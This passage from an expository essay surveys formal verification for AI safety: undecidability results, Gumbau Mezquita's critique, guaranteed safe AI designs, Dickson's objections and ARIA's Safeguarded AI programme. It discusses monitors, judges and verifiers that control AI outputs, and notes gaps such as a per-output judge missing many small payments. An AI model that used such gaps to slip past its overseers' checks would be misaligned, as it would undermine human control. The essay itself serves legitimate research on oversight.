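They also prove a version about safety, in which A judges whether programs ever enter a harmful state. It assumes that A always halts and never enters a harmful state itself. A trusted verifier of this kind will fail to certify some harmless program, but it is still sound. The harmless program in the proof is built from the verifier, so the proof doesn't show that the verifier will fail on any unrelated program. Someone who wanted to use a program built this way could add the verifier's accuracy to their trusted base.

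A version with a time limit shows that the problem doesn't depend on undecidability. A program runs A to predict whether the program itself will still be running after T steps, and halts at once if A outputs "yes". If A is accurate, the program doesn't halt within T steps, but A can't output "yes" in much less than T steps. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can immediately infer that the program will still be running. Anyone else can still find out by running the program for T steps.

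### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Melo and colleagues suggest restricting AI to machines that always halt, so that questions about their safety become decidable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that keeping everything finite doesn't help, because of a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

By Gödel's completeness theorem, a program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every structure. A larger set of sentences is true in every finite structure. For example, "if < arranges all the objects in a line, one of them comes first" is true of any finite collection but false of the fractions. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can list exactly the sentences in this larger set, so no program can decide which sentences belong to it either.

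The proof again uses Turing machines. For any machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M ending in a halt, using relations for the contents of each cell, the position of the head and the state of the machine at each time. If M halts, its run fits in a finite grid of times and cells, so the sentence is true in some finite structure. If M runs forever, the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure. A program that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure would therefore let us list all the machines that run forever, which is impossible.

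A program can list the sentences that are false in some finite structure by trying every finite structure in turn, but no program can list the sentences that are true in all of them. The reverse holds when infinite structures count too, because a program can then list the sentences that are always true but not the others.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but accepts that safety on one fixed configuration is decidable. The conclusion is right for an algorithm that must handle every system and specification. But a particular system may have a short proof that covers every configuration, even when there are infinitely many. For example, the counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step is required never to reach 7. If it has n bits of memory, with n at least 3, it wraps round when it reaches 2ⁿ. Since 2ⁿ is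 even, the counter stays even when it wraps round, so it never reaches 7, whatever n is.

Gumbau Mezquita also points out that finite problems can be far too large to solve, and gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. But the number of states doesn't determine how hard a safety property is to prove. Although finding the best move in every chess position is hopeless, it is easy to prove that a bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, because every diagonal step keeps it on the same color.

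### Predicting the next version of a program

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's paper is about programs that rewrite themselves, which it models as a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version. Under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem.

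Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe next version. But the question may be much easier for safe programs than for programs in general. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it halts on every input. Its next version gives the same output as the original on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe next version, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is correct for every safe program.

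The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose a rule builds the next version from the number m that the old program outputs on input 0. On input y, the next version runs Turing machine number m for y steps, outputs 0 if the machine is still running, and otherwise loops forever. The next version is safe exactly when machine m runs forever, so no algorithm can predict for every safe program whether its next version is safe.

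The paper's most striking claim is that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. The following rule meets the paper's conditions but contradicts the claim:

- If the old program outputs an even number on input 0, the next version adds 2 to all of the old program's outputs.
- If the old program outputs an odd number on input 0, the next version runs forever on every input.

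If the first program outputs 0 on every input, later versions output 2, 4, 6 and so on, so their behavior never stops changing. But the output is always even, so the rule's second case never arises, and by induction every version halts on every input. Someone who chooses the rule and the first program with a proof in mind can therefore certify the entire infinite series, although the same rule would make some other safe programs unsafe.

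Gumbau Mezquita also considers using one AI system to supervise another. A supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A proof checker avoids this regress because it can be much less capable than the systems it checks, but it will reject some safe ones.

### Systems built so that they have proofs

Developers can choose which systems to build, so they don't have to verify every possible one. Melo and colleagues propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. A program can list every system that can be built this way, and all of them have the property. For instance, each layer of an ordinary neural network finishes after a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers does too.

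The proof about combining components is essential because switching between two safe components can be unsafe, as with the counter that adds 2 and the counter that adds 3.

Melo and colleagues also describe a way to make any model that always halts satisfy a rule. A judge program examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed acceptable output instead. The program that blocks unapproved payments works the same way. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that looks at one output at a time could also miss harm that builds up over many outputs. For example, a judge that blocks every payment above $100 would still allow a thousand payments of $99.

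An AI agent runs a language model repeatedly, so it isn't always guaranteed to halt. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop, and they write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too. This is true when input length is limited, as in their example of a network that reads L bits and so has 2ᴸ possible inputs. It isn't true in general, because the transformer encoders that Sälzer and colleagues studied always halt, yet their safety is undecidable when inputs can be any length.

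Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* also relies on designing systems so that they have proofs. David Dalrymple and colleagues developed a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their design an AI system doesn't act on the world directly. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, its outputs first pass through an arrangement with three parts:

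- a safety specification, which states what must not happen;
- a world model, which predicts the effects of each output;
- a verifier, which checks that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a limit on a probability. For example, the verifier might prove that the chance of some component getting hotter than 15°C is at most 1%.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

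In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the worst threats from AI involve the physical world. Engineers used formal verification for the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs showed that the software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but didn't cover the landing itself or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

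Biology is harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would also be hard. Researchers at Google needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

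A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the proposals are often narrower than this. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, engineers need only prove that the machine compares every order with the list and refuses any that match. They don't have to simulate a body, but the proof provides no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

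Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers can design physical systems, as they can software, to be provably safe. He also argues that physicists already know the laws that govern everything in ordinary life. This point doesn't help much, because nobody can calculate from those laws how a virus will affect a patient or how a voter will react to a message. His example of bridges is more persuasive. Engineers have rules for building safe bridges, and a proof assistant could check that a new design follows them. But the evidence that the rules keep bridges standing would still come from experiments and the millions of bridges already in use.

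Omohundro also points out that proofs about physical systems don't always require simulation, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its speed, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. The equation of motion is mv′ = −kx, and the energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The energy E, a Lyapunov function for the spring, has rate of change E′ = mvv′ + kxv = −kxv + kxv = 0. It stays constant, so the distance never exceeds √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving.

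The same example shows why a model doesn't have to be exact. A real spring has friction, which may be hard to measure. But friction always acts against the motion, so it can only reduce the energy, and the limit on the distance still holds. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues more generally that a model can leave many details open, as long as everything it does specify is true. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof.

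But the proof about the spring fails if someone hits the weight or the spring wears out. No proof can show that the model has allowed for everything that could happen. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the approach therefore only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time working out the threats directly.

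Defenders of guaranteed safe AI would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If they differ, the system hands control to a simpler backup. In one design, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety a couple of steps later, so the model has to be right for only a short time. This suits a power grid or a drone, where sensors can reveal a problem in time to correct it. It would be much less useful against a persuasive lie or a new virus, because the damage may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it.

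Dickson is right that a proof can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. But every other way of making AI safe also relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least puts them in writing, where people can examine them. Formal proof is most promising where engineers control most of the environment, such as computer hardware, access rules and machines with few moving parts. For threats that depend on how people or living cells respond, nobody has a model that is both reliably true and precise enough to be useful.

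### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through verified "gatekeepers".

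In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems, and moved the £18 million set aside for training models to software tools for modelling and proof. In an interview published that November (ARIA 2025), Dalrymple describes a toolkit that would cover software and hardware in general, not only the control of physical systems. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved an assumption behind the original plan, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

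Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, is now its director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July offered funding to teams that verify security-critical components and to teams that try to break them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

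Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that Dalrymple, while still director, told the *Guardian* that the science needed to show advanced AI is reliable will probably not arrive in time. He thinks the next best option is to control the harm it could do. Verified software could help with that even if nobody can prove the AI itself safe.

The revised plan also includes work on helping people check specifications. Ammann expects AI agents to produce more proofs than any human team could read. People would then concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, using tools that point out edge cases, counterexamples and unstated assumptions.
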